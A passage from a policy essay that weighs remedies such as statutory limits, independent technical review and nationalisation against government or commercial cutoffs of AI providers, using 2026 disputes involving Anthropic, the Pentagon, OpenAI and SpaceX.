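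The Pentagon case shows that writing such a rule into law may not be enough. One of the laws Hegseth used to designate Anthropic already required him to explain to Congress why milder measures would not work. He did not, but Anthropic still had to spend almost six months in court before Judge Lin struck down the designation under that law.

#### Independent review

Reviewers would probably have made the most difference in the Pentagon case. An engineer with access to the department's network could have checked the claim about a kill switch before anyone acted on it. This might not have saved the contract, since the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation without relying on that claim. But a ban at the housing regulator would have been harder to justify.

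In June, reviewers could have asked to see the jailbreak and tried it on other models. Anthropic needed about two weeks for its own tests, so a three-day review might not have settled how serious the problem was. It could at least have shown whether the government had more than the verbal evidence it gave Anthropic. If the reviewers had agreed with the government, foreign customers would have had a better reason to accept the order.

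Review makes less sense in the Cursor case, because OpenAI had a contractual right to leave and the dispute was about whether it could trust SpaceX's future behaviour. Reviewing every such commercial dispute would be slow and expensive. A rule could cover only disputes that threaten a critical service.

#### Public takeover

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders propose a remedy for a different danger, that investors may abandon the leading AI companies. They argue that these companies may never make a lasting profit, because their models are expensive to train and lose most of their value within months, while competitors give similar ones away. If investors do abandon the companies, Schneier and Sanders want the United States to take them over. National laboratories would develop the models,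 and regional bodies would run the computers much as public utilities supply water and electricity.

Neither company has collapsed, and none of the three cutoffs happened because a provider ran out of money, so the proposal would not have changed any of them. There is some evidence of the price pressure Schneier and Sanders describe. Ramp found in its August update that the effective price of a million tokens had fallen 41% from its March peak, to $0.68. Customers were still buying more, though not necessarily enough to make up for the lower price.

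A government takeover could help a hospital whose AI provider went bankrupt, a situation in which ordinary contracts offer very little protection. The government could keep the model running for a few months while customers moved elsewhere, and it would not have to own the company permanently. Schneier and Sanders also hope that public models would be open and transparent. If that meant publishing the weights, the new agency would lose most of the four powers over anyone who downloaded them.

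David Sacks warned against nationalisation in June, when Trump was considering public stakes in AI companies, according to Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*. The events of 2026 suggest a more specific objection for critical operators, which is that a national laboratory would answer to the same government that wanted to cut off its customers. Anthropic could sue over the order in February and publicly dispute the one in June because it was separate from the government. Congress could try to protect a national laboratory with a fixed budget and independent managers, but a foreign hospital would have little reason to feel safer.
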